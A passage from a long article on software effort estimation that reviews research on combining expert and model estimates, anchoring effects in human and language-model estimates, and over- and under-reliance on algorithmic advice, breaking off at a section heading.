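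All 14 participants were experienced, but their experience did not prevent a large overestimate. The experiment had no novices and only one project, so it cannot show whether less experienced people would have done worse.

### How much weight each estimate deserves

Researchers who study forecasting have worked out when it helps to combine two estimates. Suppose that neither the expert nor the model is too high or too low on average. Let s_e be the standard deviation of the expert's errors, s_m that of the model's errors, and r the correlation between them. If a company gives the expert's estimate a weight of w and the model's a weight of 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is:

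w² × s_e² + (1 − w)² × s_m² + 2 × w × (1 − w) × r × s_e × s_m

The weight on the expert that makes this as small as possible is:

w = (s_m² − r × s_e × s_m) / (s_e² + s_m² − 2 × r × s_e × s_m)

For example, suppose the model's errors have a spread of 100 hours, the expert's have a spread of 150, and the correlation between them is 0.2. The best weight on the expert is (10,000 − 3,000) / (22,500 + 10,000 − 6,000), or about 0.26. The combined estimate then has a spread of about 90 hours, so the company gains from including the expert's estimate even though she is less accurate than the model.

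The table shows how this changes with the expert's accuracy and the correlation, with the model's spread always at 100 hours.

| Expert's spread | Correlation | Best weight on the expert | Combined spread with the best weight | Combined spread with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 71 | 71 |
| 150 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 90 | 98 |
| 150 | 0.6 | 0.07 | 100 | 112 |
| 300 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 99 | 167 |

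If the expert's and the model's estimates have equal spreads and independent errors, the best weight for each is one half, and the combined estimate has a spread nearly 30% smaller than either alone. An expert with a spread of 300 hours, as an inexperienced junior might have, barely improves on the model's estimates even with the best weight. Averaging that junior's estimates equally with the model's would be much less accurate than using the model alone.

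Even a fairly good expert can be useless as a second opinion if her errors are highly correlated with the model's. If her errors have a spread of 150 and the model's have a spread of 100, her estimate should get no weight once the correlation reaches two thirds. An expert who has already seen the model's number may well make errors very similar to the model's because of anchoring.

Domain expertise can therefore make an expert's errors smaller, and also less like the model's, because she is using facts that the model was not given. A reviewer with long general experience but no knowledge of the particular project may have only the first advantage, or neither.

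A study of tasks on a medical records system shows how averaging can work when errors differ. MacDonell and Shepperd, in *Combining techniques to optimize effort predictions in software project management*, compared project managers' estimates with those of a regression model and a program that copied similar past tasks. They found little or even negative covariance between the accuracy of the three methods, so when one did badly, another often did well. They tested the methods on two sets of 26 tasks and added up the errors in hours:

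| Method | Total error, first set | Total error, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Project managers | 296 | 410 |
| Similar past tasks | 254 | 360 |
| Regression | 241 | 223 |
| Simple average of the three | 214 | 226 |

The simple average was 11% better than the best single method on the first set and about level with it on the second. This is a good result for a crude rule that gave a third of the weight to the project managers, who were the least accurate in both sets. The managers tended to underestimate, which was probably a weakness of this group, and the study doesn't report how much experience they had.

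Averaging can also make estimates much worse, as Ihsine and Ihsine (2026) show in *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* They used records of 145 projects that Kitchenham, Pfleeger and colleagues had collected at one company, including the estimate people made at the start of each project. Ihsine and Ihsine combined these human estimates with estimates from three models. They repeatedly fitted the models to 70% of the projects and tested them on the rest.

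The human estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.27. Giving the human estimate and the three model estimates equal weight raised the typical error to a factor of about 1.58, and did worse than the human estimate alone in all 100 tests. The correlation between human and model errors was only 0.31 to 0.34, which should favour combining them, but the models were much less accurate. The models also made nearly the same errors as each other, with an average correlation of 0.92, so equal weighting gave three quarters of the weight to what was nearly a single inaccurate estimate.

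When the researchers instead based each method's weight on its errors on earlier test projects, the combined estimate was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.28. This was almost as accurate as the human estimates because the models received little weight. On three other datasets, which contained no human estimates, combining models lowered the average error by 1% to 9%, but none of these reductions was statistically significant.

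The human estimates in this company were unusually good, and the models used only function points. The company also often averaged the results of two or more methods, so some of the recorded estimates were already combinations. Kitchenham and colleagues found that these averages had an error of 27%, slightly worse than the 25% for expert judgement alone, though the company may have used averages for harder projects. A better model might have improved the estimates, but a company with estimators this good should test that on its own past projects before averaging.

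Another way to combine estimates is to let a group discuss them. In the Delphi method, several experts estimate separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. In a 2021 experiment, *Enhancing Delphi Method with Algorithmic Estimates for Software Effort Estimation*, participants also saw three algorithmic estimates, from function points, COCOMO and a similar method called use case points. The group's estimates were significantly more accurate than individual experts' estimates. They were only slightly more accurate than a statistical combination of those individual estimates, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

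So most of the benefit may have come from using several people, and a company could get that benefit by averaging their estimates without a meeting. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the algorithmic estimates. Isolating it would require a second group that followed the same procedure without seeing the algorithmic estimates.

Language models can now also take part in such discussions, and developers who worked with Bui and colleagues' agents said they trusted the agents and would recommend them. But the professionals in Myrtveit and Stensrud's study saw no benefit from models that had roughly halved their errors, so users' opinions of a tool are a poor measure of how much it helps. An agent that revises its estimate after seeing everyone else's may also share their errors, and its agreement would then be weaker evidence than an independent estimate.

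### Evidence from forecasting and other work

Studies of company forecasting have much larger samples. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin, Lawrence and Nikolopoulos, 2009) covers more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Software produced the initial forecasts, and planners adjusted many of them. In three of the four companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made the forecasts worse.

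A likely reason is that planners made large changes when they knew something important, such as a coming promotion, and small changes when they felt that a number looked wrong. One software reviewer might raise an estimate of 91 person-months to 130 because the only developer who understands the payment code is leaving, while another might change it to 95 for no particular reason. If the same pattern holds in software, the first reviewer is more likely to be right. No software study in Jørgensen's review tests this.

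The planners' upward adjustments were also much less likely to help than their downward ones, which the researchers took as a sign of optimism about sales. In software, optimism usually makes people expect less work, so a company should probably be more suspicious when a reviewer lowers a model's estimate. The comparison is limited because sales planners see results every month and can learn from them far sooner than someone who estimates a 14-month project.

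In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems on many kinds of task. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

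A combination with the best weights should not do worse than its better member, so the losses suggest that people often gave the AI's judgement too much or too little weight. Perhaps people who know more about a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong. Myrtveit and Stensrud's seniors were more accurate than the analogy model but not the regression model. If they followed this pattern, they would have improved the analogy model's estimates and made the regression model's worse. The results for all 68 professionals went in those directions, but about two thirds of them were juniors, who were less accurate than either model.

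## Anchoring: how a number already seen shapes the reviewer's estimate

A reviewer can give a model's estimate too much weight without meaning to. If she reads "600 hours" before thinking about the work, she may settle on 500, even though she would have estimated 400 from the requirements alone. This effect is called anchoring, because the number a person has already seen, the anchor, pulls their own estimate toward it.

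The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated anchoring with a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100, in an experiment that Jorge Aranda describes in his thesis on software estimation. They spun the wheel in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median answer was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among people who saw a 65. The usual explanation is that people start from the number, move away from it until they reach an answer that seems plausible, and stop too soon.

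### When moving towards a number is reasonable

Moving towards a number is often sensible. If a formula fits the company's last thirty projects well and gives 600 hours, a reviewer who raises an estimate from 400 to 500 is learning from good evidence. The number on the wheel has nothing to do with Africa, so it should not have changed anyone's estimate. Researchers therefore test for anchoring by checking whether an uninformative number moves the estimate. They give people the same description of a job with different numbers, chosen at random, and compare their answers.

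They can express the size of the effect as an anchoring index:

Anchoring index = difference between the groups' typical estimates / difference between the anchors

For the wheel of fortune, the anchoring index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. Unlike the weight of advice, the index does not require anyone to estimate before seeing the number, but it measures a bias only if the number was uninformative.

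In *Myth Buster*, Valerdi told 36 engineering students and 48 practitioners that the cost model COSYSMO put a project at 100 person-months, and that a similar project at their organisation had taken 110. The students' predictions averaged 112 and the practitioners' 110. Valerdi concluded that engineers trust their intuition more than models. However, a finished project of the same scope is good evidence, and preferring it to a model's output is hardly a matter of intuition. The experiment also cannot show whether the model's figure influenced the answers, because everyone saw the same 100. Testing that would have required showing some participants a different figure, such as 150.

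Researchers also use "anchor" for a starting point that people choose deliberately, such as the productivity rates that four of the five managers in *Software-Effort Estimation* began with. Starting this way is reasonable if the rate comes from similar work.

### A starting figure in a simulated project

The psychologist Robin Hogarth argued that experiments in which people answer only once make anchoring look worse than it is, because in most real work people adjust repeatedly as they get feedback. He compared them to a marksman who may step closer to the target after every shot and will eventually hit it even if his first shots are poor.

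Costello (1992), in *Anchoring-and-Adjustment in Software Project Management*, replied that the quantity a software manager is estimating changes, because her estimates affect how many people work on the project. He tested this with the simulator built on Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's model. His supervisor, Sengupta, later used the same simulator in *The Experience Trap*. The participants were 34 graduate students at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, who had about ten years of work experience on average but no significant experience managing software projects.

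Each student acted as assistant to the manager of two simulated projects, one starting with a productivity forecast about a third too low and the other with a forecast about 50% too high. On the first project, for example, the real team had completed 0.27 tasks per person-day, and students saw a forecast of either 0.18 or 0.41. Every 40 working days, students received progress reports and gave a new estimate of the team's average productivity, which the simulator then used to set the number of staff.

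The starting figure affected the students' estimates throughout the period Costello compared, up to day 200 (F = 7.76, p = 0.007). It accounted for about 11% of the variation, calculated from his sums of squares and excluding differences between the two projects. The gap between the groups did not narrow detectably as more reports came in, so five rounds of feedback did not remove the influence of the first number.

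Part of this influence may have been reasonable. The students knew that the forecast came from past projects, and they had been taught that early progress reports tend to follow the budget instead of the real state of the work. Three students who recorded their thoughts also lowered their estimates to make the simulator hire more people early on, so their numbers did not always reflect what they believed.

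The effect on the projects themselves was mixed. These are the average completion times in working days, combining students who ran each project first with those who ran it second:

| Project | Target | Low starting figure | High starting figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grew from 396 to 610 tasks | 320 | 502 | 359 |
| Stayed at about 1,866 tasks | 362 | 339 | 352 |

On the growing project, the low figure was associated with a delay of more than 140 days, about two standard deviations. On the stable project, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance. Costello suggests that students understood the growing project less well and so relied more on the number they were given.

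In the simulator, a low productivity figure leads to a bigger team with more overhead, which plausibly explains the delay. But some of the delay would have happened without anchoring, because the simulator used the starting figure to set staffing for the first 40 days, before any student could change it.

Abdel-Hamid, Sengupta and Ronan (1993), in *Software project control*, also found that anchoring with cautious adjustment explained how people made decisions in a simulated project. In an earlier experiment that Ronan ran in 1990, participants again relied on the initial productivity figure. That simulator did not use their estimates, so the target stayed fixed, much as Hogarth had imagined, and the anchor still had an effect.

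### Guesses, deadlines and expectations

Most experiments on anchoring in software ask for only one estimate. Aranda ran one such experiment, which he published with Easterbrook in 2005. He gave 18 graduate students and five software professionals a ten-page description of a system for analysing foreign trade statistics, along with three pages about the client and the development team. The only difference between the groups was a remark by a manager at the client, who admitted to having no experience with software projects. He guessed that the work would take about 2 months in one version and 20 months in another, and made no guess in the third.

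| Manager's guess | Participants | Average estimate, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 9 | 6.8 |
| None | 6 | 8.3 |
| 20 months | 8 | 17.4 |

The anchoring index is (17.4 − 6.8) / 18, or about 0.59. Participants had good reason to ignore the guess, since the manager had said that he might be wrong and was waiting for their calculations. The high guess roughly doubled the estimates, but the low one made no statistically clear difference. Participants may have been optimistic without it, or the groups may have been too small to show an effect.

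Giving a range did not help much. On average, participants thought they might be wrong by 26% either way. But the longest durations the 2-month group considered averaged 8.7 months, and the shortest the 20-month group considered averaged 12.8 months. A client reading one of these ranges would have had little idea how much a stranger's guess had influenced it.

Using a model may not prevent anchoring either, because people still choose its inputs. Seven participants relied mainly on a model, and their estimates averaged 12.5 months after the low guess and 20.7 months after the high one. With only two or three people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

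In another experiment, described in *The Impact of Customer Expectation on Software Development Effort Estimates*, Jørgensen and Sjøberg (2004) told participants how much effort the customer expected a short task to need. According to Aranda, the expectation affected the final estimates even though the participants had first broken the work down into activities. An orderly list of activities can hide an anchor's influence, because the estimator can trim each item slightly until the total looks right.

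The largest distortions come from numbers that people reject. Science Norway's *This makes us miss the mark in completion time* reports experiments by the psychologist Erik Løhre with 381 professional developers. In one, Løhre asked some of them whether a searchable library system would take less than ten hours. That group then estimated 30 hours, while a control group that saw no number estimated about 60. In another, he asked how likely it was that a web application with maps would take less than 1,000 hours. Nearly all the developers thought 1,000 hours was enough, but they then estimated 160 hours on average, compared with 40 in the control group.

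These effects look different on a linear scale but similar on a logarithmic one. The ten-hour question moved estimates 60% of the way from the control group's answer to the anchor, and the 1,000-hour question moved them only about 13% of the way. But people may think about effort in ratios. Ten hours is a sixth of the 60-hour control estimate and halved it, while 1,000 hours is 25 times the 40-hour control estimate and quadrupled it. On a logarithmic scale, both groups moved about two fifths of the way. An absurdly high number can therefore greatly distort an estimate even when its anchoring index is low.

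*Numerical anchors and their strong effects on software development effort estimates* (Løhre and Jørgensen, 2016) reported strong anchoring effects, and other researchers have found them in larger samples. Mair and Shepperd (2014) ran seven experiments in which professional developers estimated the productivity of their own projects, a subject they presumably knew well. In total, 202 developers saw a high anchor and 208 saw a low one. The anchor accounted for about a quarter of the variation in their estimates, which corresponds to a gap between the groups of a little over one standard deviation.

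A request can also contain an anchor without suggesting an answer. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik asked some software professionals how much effort a website for ordering dinner at work would need. They asked others how much of it a team could complete in one week before asking about the rest. The median estimate was 220 hours with the ordinary question and 85 hours when the question about one week came first. When they repeated this with developers estimating their own work, the medians were 200 and 120 hours, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

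### The field experiment with 46 companies

People in an hour-long experiment may rely on any number they see, because their answers have no consequences. Jørgensen and Grimstad therefore paid 46 outsourcing companies in various countries to estimate the same five projects. Aranda (2011) reports in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates* that they randomly gave each company either the original specification or an altered one. The changes were a shorter text with the same content, a mention of how little effort the old system had taken, a mention of the client's unrealistically low cost expectations, and a short development period starting a few months ahead.

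Jørgensen and Grimstad describe the effects as "much smaller" than those of similar changes in the laboratory. Aranda adds that most of the effects seem real but are often too weak to be statistically significant, and he counts his own experiment among those with stronger results.

If half of the 46 companies received each version, a gap as large as Mair and Shepperd's would almost certainly have shown up, but a gap half that size would have been missed about half the time. So anchoring in ordinary company estimates is probably much weaker than the famous experiments suggest, but it could still be large enough to matter in a budget.

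The difference probably has several causes. Companies could spend longer on the work, consult colleagues and look at their own records. The changes were also less extreme than a choice between 2 and 20 months, and the shorter text was not a numerical anchor. The field experiment is the best guide to how much a stray remark in a specification affects a professional estimate, but there are few others like it. *SEXTAMT* (Matsubara, Gadelha and colleagues, 2022) collected 131 papers on what influences expert estimates and found that most of the research took place in laboratories. Of the 235 influences that the papers examined, 166 appeared in only one paper.

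Anchoring may be stronger when a reviewer has to approve a model's estimate. Aranda cites psychological research in which anchors worked only if people paid enough attention to them, and worked better if they were possible answers to the question. A client's hopes on page nine of a specification are easy to overlook, but a reviewer cannot avoid the number she is reviewing, and it is always a possible answer. Some of its influence is justified, since the model's estimate is usually informative, but a bad estimate may influence her almost as much as a good one.

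### Whether experience protects the reviewer

The experiments leave little doubt that professionals are anchored too, since Løhre's participants and Mair and Shepperd's were all professionals. *Software development estimation biases* (Aranda, 2012) describes another study by Jørgensen and Grimstad, who think irrelevant information is one reason estimates are so often too low. They hired 374 developers at outsourcing companies to find out how this bias works and how robust it is.

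It is much less clear whether experienced people are anchored less than novices. Thirteen of Aranda's 23 participants said they had taken part in estimating at least one real project, perhaps a small one. Their estimates averaged 7.8 months after the low guess, 9.0 with no guess and 17.8 after the high one. Their anchoring index is about 0.56, compared with 0.59 for the whole group, so they were anchored almost as strongly, but each average rests on only four or five people. The experiment also did not test domain expertise, because Aranda chose foreign trade statistics as a subject he did not expect anyone to be familiar with.

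Other studies are more encouraging. Aranda cites a study of property prices by Northcraft and Neale, in which anchors influenced experienced people, but less than they influenced inexperienced people. He also cites experiments by Wilson and colleagues, who found that people who knew more about a subject were less susceptible to anchoring.

If people move away from an anchor only until they reach a plausible answer, knowledge of similar projects should reduce the anchor's effect. Suppose a model estimates a job at 900 hours. A developer who considers anything from 200 to 800 hours plausible may stop at 800. One who remembers two similar jobs that took 350 and 420 hours will consider a much narrower range, perhaps 300 to 500, and should stop at about 500. Twenty years of work on unrelated projects would not narrow the range in the same way. This is a conjecture, but it fits Costello's suggestion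 that students relied more on the starting figure in the project they understood less well.

None of these researchers compared experts with novices using a model's estimate as the anchor, so whether experienced reviewers resist a model's number better than junior ones is untested in software. Valerdi's practitioners, who averaged 12 years in cost estimation, gave nearly the same answers as students with at most two years, but this does not answer the question because the model's figure never varied. A proper test would give senior and junior reviewers the same project, show them randomly chosen figures that they believed came from a model, and compare how far the figures shifted each group's estimates.

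Such a test would also have to account for trust in the model. An experienced reviewer might move less toward the model's estimate because she has a firm view of her own, which would be useful, or because she dislikes models, which would not help when the model is right.

### Counting the model twice

Many companies average a reviewer's estimate with the model's. This works badly if the reviewer has already moved her estimate towards the model's. Suppose she would have estimated 400 hours on her own, but says 500 after seeing the model's 600. The company then averages 500 and 600 to get 550. It believes it has weighted the two sources equally, but the model has three quarters of the weight, because 550 is three quarters of the way from her original 400 to the model's 600.

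In general, if the company gives the reviewer's estimate a weight of v, and she has already moved a share a of the way to the model, then:

Model's total weight = 1 − v × (1 − a)

With v and a both at 0.5, this is 0.75. Adding another anchored reviewer doesn't solve the problem. If a colleague would have said 350 but also moves halfway to the model's 600, he says 475. The average of 500, 475 and 600 is 525, but it would have been 450 if both reviewers had estimated independently. The model has two thirds of the weight in this average, even though the three estimates appear to count equally.

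The double counting is also hard to detect afterwards. The company's records show estimates of 500 and 600 hours, so the reviewer and the model appear to disagree by 100 hours when their real disagreement was 200. A manager who treats close agreement as a sign of certainty will be too confident in 550 hours.

The harm this does depends on the reviewer. The table uses the formula for combined errors from the previous section. The model's errors have a spread of 100 hours and a correlation of 0.2 with the errors the reviewer makes before she sees the model's number. In every case, the company averages the two estimates with equal weight.

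| Spread of the reviewer's own errors | Combined spread if she estimates independently | Combined spread if she first moves halfway to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 78 |
| 100 | 77 | 84 |
| 300 | 167 | 116 |

Anchoring does the most harm when the reviewer is better than the model, because it keeps much of what she knows out of the final estimate. When she is much worse than the model, anchoring improves the estimate by limiting her influence. This could explain some of the improvement that juniors show when they see a model's estimate. It would be a poor reason to pay for a review, though, since the company could get an even more accurate estimate by using the model alone.

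A company that knows its reviewer has seen the model's number can take her 500 as the combined estimate, though it won't know how much the model's number shifted her estimate. To separate her judgment from the model's output, the company needs an estimate she made before seeing that number.

### Numbers in a language model's prompt

Language models can produce a similar pattern in their estimates. In 2025, Çalıklı and Alhamed's *Impact of Request Formats on Effort Estimation* repeated Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik's experiment with GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They took 704 user stories (short descriptions of what a user wants from the software) from three open-source projects and grouped them into 88 sets of eight. Some prompts asked how much effort the whole set would take to develop. Others first asked how many stories the team could finish in one, two or four weeks, counting a week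 as 30 working hours, and then asked about the rest.

| Time frame in the prompt | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 2,850 | 1,000 |
| One week (30 hours) | 150 | 150 | 135 |
| Two weeks (60 hours) | 220 | 195 | 180 |
| Four weeks (120 hours) | 360 | 360 | 300 |

The table shows median estimates in hours for the same user stories in every row. Between the one-week and four-week prompts, each extra hour in the time frame added about 2.3 hours to the estimates from GPT-4 and Llama, and 1.8 to Gemini's.

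An index above 1 is odd, because a simple pull towards a number should never move an estimate further than the number itself moved. The models may have guessed how many periods the stories needed and multiplied by the length of a period. GPT-4's median was five periods when each lasted one week and three when each lasted four, so the total rose from five weeks to twelve. Çalıklı and Alhamed sensibly describe the patterns as "analogous to" anchoring. For a manager, the cause matters less than the fact that a planning detail with no bearing on the amount of work more than doubled the estimate.

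The experiment does not show which estimates were more accurate, since Çalıklı and Alhamed did not compare them with hours worked. A figure of 4,000 hours for eight user stories looks far too high, and the time frame may well have made the estimate more accurate. GPT-4's median also fell, from 4,000 hours to 800, when the prompt gave it the role of a developer who would do the work instead of a project manager whose developers would do it. All three models are now at least two years old, and current ones may behave differently, so a company should check the model it uses by changing an irrelevant number in the prompt and asking again.

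If a language model's estimates shift toward numbers in its prompt, a manager can mistake her own guess for a second opinion. Suppose she thinks a job will take 300 hours, and the model would estimate 500 from the requirements alone. She writes in the prompt that the team expects about 300 hours and asks for an estimate. If the model moves four fifths of the way to her number, it returns 340. She takes the close match as independent support and budgets 320 hours, the average of the two. Her guess then has nine tenths of the weight in the budget, and the model's 500-hour estimate has one tenth. If she had left her number out of the prompt, the average would have been 400.

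She may do this without typing a guess. A requirements document can mention the client's budget, a deadline or the cost of the old system, the same kinds of detail that Jørgensen and Grimstad added to their specifications. Asking several language models offers little protection if they all receive the same document. Without a time frame, the three medians in the table ranged from 1,000 to 4,000 hours, but adding a frame of one week to the prompt brought them all to between 135 and 150 hours.

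Çalıklı and Alhamed suggest using this sensitivity by giving the model similar finished projects with their actual effort. This is reasonable because such numbers are informative and a good estimator should follow them. They also suggest that practitioners use the model's answer as an anchor and refine it, which is riskier. If the prompt contained the manager's guess, a reviewer who refines the answer also starts from that guess and may have no way of knowing it.

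## Too little and too much reliance on algorithmic advice

Anchoring can make a reviewer follow a model's estimate without meaning to. She can also deliberately follow or reject it, and either decision can be a mistake. Researchers usually identify these mistakes by the outcome. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets out the usual definitions, under which people over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice.

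Counting such mistakes is easy but is a poor way to judge a reviewer, because nobody knows the actual effort when she has to decide. It is fairer to judge her by what she could have known at the time. By that standard, over-reliance still means following an estimate despite good reason to depart from it, but under-reliance means departing from it when the evidence she had, or could easily have got, favoured following it.

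### Four cases

Suppose a model estimates that a project will take 91 person-months, and the reviewer either accepts this estimate or raises it to 130. The project then takes either 91 person-months, in which case the model was right, or 130, in which case it was wrong.

| | Reviewer accepts 91 | Reviewer raises it to 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Project takes 91 | Correct by outcome, but over-reliance if she ignored clear signs of trouble | Under-reliance by outcome, but sound if she had clear signs of trouble |
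| Project takes 130 | Over-reliance by outcome, but sound if she had no sign of trouble | Correct by outcome, but under-reliance if she had no good reason |

Suppose a reviewer knows that the only developer who understands the payment code has resigned. She relies too much on the algorithm if she leaves its estimate at 91, even if the developer then decides to stay and the project takes exactly 91. Raising the estimate to 130 is a sound decision, even if he stays and 130 turns out to be much too high.

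Now suppose she has no such information and accepts the estimate of 91. Halfway through, the client doubles the number of reports it wants, and the project takes 130. Unless this client was known for late requests, she could hardly have done better.

The most misleading case is a reviewer who departs from the model for a bad reason and happens to be right. Suppose she dislikes formulas and adds 39 person-months to whatever they give, which raises the model's estimate from 91 to 130. A late request from the client then brings the project to 130, matching her estimate. She still under-relied on the model, because her adjustment had nothing to do with the request. She will probably remember the project as proof of her judgement, but the same habit will spoil her next estimate.

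Counting by outcome can also make a sensible policy look careless. Suppose a model's estimate is closer than the reviewer's on 80 projects out of 100, but she can't tell which 80. If she must choose between the two estimates, she should always choose the model's, but 20 of those choices would count as over-reliance. If she instead chose her own estimate on a random half of the projects, she would reduce over-reliance to about 10 cases but add about 40 cases of under-reliance.

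Judging people by their reasons is harder because someone has to decide which reasons are good, and most experiments record only what people chose. What the participants knew about the quality of the advice therefore matters.

### Professionals who discount advice

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore compared 70 US national security professionals, whose work involves forecasting, with 301 lay people. Everyone guessed the weight of a person in a photograph. They then estimated the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017. Participants then all saw the same advice and could revise their answers. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came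 from people.

The professionals gave all the advice little weight, less than the 0.30 typical when people take advice from one another. Lay people gave the advice more weight, especially when they thought it came from an algorithm. In an earlier experiment with the same photograph, other lay people gave an average weight of 0.45 to the algorithm's advice and 0.30 to advice from people.

The professionals' caution made their forecasts less accurate. Logg and colleagues scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the probability and what happened, then adding the same squared gap for the opposite event. The advice gave Tesla a 20% chance of meeting its target, and Tesla missed it, so the advice scored 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The lay people did better than the professionals when the advice came from an algorithm, but the two groups did about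 equally well when it came from people.

The evidence that professionals discount advice is much firmer than the evidence that doing so made them less accurate, because this accuracy result depends on only three events, two of which were close. Tesla delivered 76,230 cars. If it had delivered another 4,000, the same advice would have scored 1.28, and following it would have looked like a mistake. The sanctions came two days before the deadline, so the advice, which gave them a probability of 12%, received a poor score of 1.55.

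It is also unclear how far they under-relied on the advice, given what they could have known. They had some reason to take it seriously, because they had read about the forecasting tournament behind it, in which thousands of people competed, but they had not seen the algorithm's record. They also heavily discounted advice from people, which suggests confidence in their own judgement more than a particular dislike of algorithms.

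### Giving up on a model after seeing it err

Better evidence of under-reliance comes from people who had seen how the model performed. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants, none chosen for expertise. In one, participants played an admissions officer and used facts from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some first practised on 15 students and saw each student's actual result alongside their own forecast, a statistical model's, or both. They then chose whether their bonus for ten more students would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

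People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the studies with students, and 90–97% larger in two studies where they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This was generally true even of participants who saw the model do better, who made up 83% of the 741 people shown both sets of forecasts.

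Confidence ratings suggest why. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. People's confidence in themselves was only slightly lower when they had seen their own errors (2.47, compared with 2.70), and that difference could be due to chance.

The lay people who were enthusiastic about algorithms in the other experiment had never seen the algorithm make a mistake, so their enthusiasm doesn't necessarily conflict with this finding. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants also preferred the model, or had no preference, until they saw it err.

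A software manager will see her model err, because no estimating model is exactly right. She may also see less of her own errors than these participants did. If the budget used the model's 91 person-months and the project took 120, the model's error is on record. She would have estimated 75 herself, but no record shows that, so she can easily believe she would have come closer. People may not notice even when a model has helped them, as the professionals in Myrtveit and Stensrud's experiment showed.

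Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) later found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. To get managers to use the model, a company might therefore tolerate small adjustments that don't improve the estimates.

### IT support staff with a tool that was usually right

In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury studied work much closer to software. They ran their experiment at a large Indian technology company, where IT staff resolve "help tickets", or reports of problems such as a forgotten password or a broken server. The company keeps more than 7,000 runbooks, which are instructions for fixing recurring problems, and finding the right one can take 30 minutes. It had built a tool that compares a ticket's text with the runbooks, lists the most likely ones, and carries out the one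 a person picks. The tool's top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, though participants did not know this.

The 153 participants were volunteers with an hour's training on the tool. Each had four hours to resolve eight tickets, four by hand and four with the tool, in random order of method. The two sets usually contained the same four problems, with small changes in details such as the user's name. Allen and Choudhury measured domain experience as total years in IT, which ranged from 0 to 15.

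Overall, the tool made almost no difference. Staff resolved 70% of tickets with it and 68% by hand. But the results varied greatly with experience:

| Years in IT | Participants | Change with the tool, all tickets | Change with the tool, problems seen for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 45 | −21 points | −29 points |
| 4–6 | 44 | +16 points | −1 point |
| 7–9 | 26 | +20 points | +21 points |
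| 10 or more | 38 | −5 points | +5 points |

The changes of five points or less could be due to chance. The gain for people with four to six years disappears when the comparison leaves out problems they had already encountered. Only the gain at seven to nine years remains in both columns, and it comes from 26 people. But several other checks supported the general pattern of a rise followed by a fall.

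Allen and Choudhury explain this pattern by two opposing effects of experience. It improves people's ability to spot bad advice, quickly at first and then more slowly, but it also makes them more averse to advice, including good advice. Suppose a tool is right in 90 cases out of 100. A newcomer might catch one of the ten errors but reject two good answers, doing slightly worse than the tool alone. Someone with eight years' experience might catch six errors and reject four good answers, a net gain of two. A veteran might catch seven errors but reject 12 good answers, a net loss of five.

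The behavioral records only partly fit this explanation. Veterans did reject many correct suggestions, but the least experienced rejected about as many, which the researchers had not expected. The two groups seem to have had different reasons. Newcomers tended to give up on harder tickets, which took their colleagues about nine minutes longer. In interviews, they said they had not known enough to judge the suggestion and would rather leave a ticket than get it wrong. Veterans gave up on tickets that were no harder than the ones they attempted. They felt responsible for any damage to connected systems, and one with 13 years' experience said, "We cannot blindly run the executor script or runbook."

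Some of those refusals may have been sound. Suppose a veteran knows that the tool is right 90% of the time and that refusing its suggestion means a 30-minute search. Accepting the suggestion saves the half hour but carries a 10% chance of running the wrong command. If a wrong command takes more than about five hours to fix, refusing is the better choice. The experiment measured only resolved tickets, so every such refusal counted as a failure.

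Both kinds of mistake were common. Staff rejected the top suggestion 16% of the time when it was right and accepted it 63% of the time when it was wrong. Rejecting good advice was still the more frequent mistake, because most of the advice was good. Staff ended up with the right runbook for 80% of tickets, while taking the top suggestion every time would have given 90%. The company still needed them, however, because somebody also had to check details such as the server address before the tool could fix the problem.

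An experienced manager reviewing an estimate is in a similar position to these veterans. The model may have been trained on her own company's history, she often cannot see how it produced its estimate, and she will have to explain the result if it is wrong. But a help ticket has a right answer, and in this experiment that answer was always on the tool's list. A manager reviewing an estimate can move part way towards the model's number, and she won't find out for months whether that was the right decision.

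The study is also limited by measuring experience in years of IT work, which is not the same as domain expertise. None of the participants was older than about 35, so the veterans would be mid-career staff in many companies. A year of work probably also teaches people more about fixing servers than about estimating projects, because a support worker sees hundreds of results a year. Allen and Choudhury expect aversion to outweigh ability sooner in work where causes are hard to trace. If they are right, a software manager could come to resist a model's advice without ever getting much better at spotting its errors.

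### Trusting one's own plan, and trusting the machine

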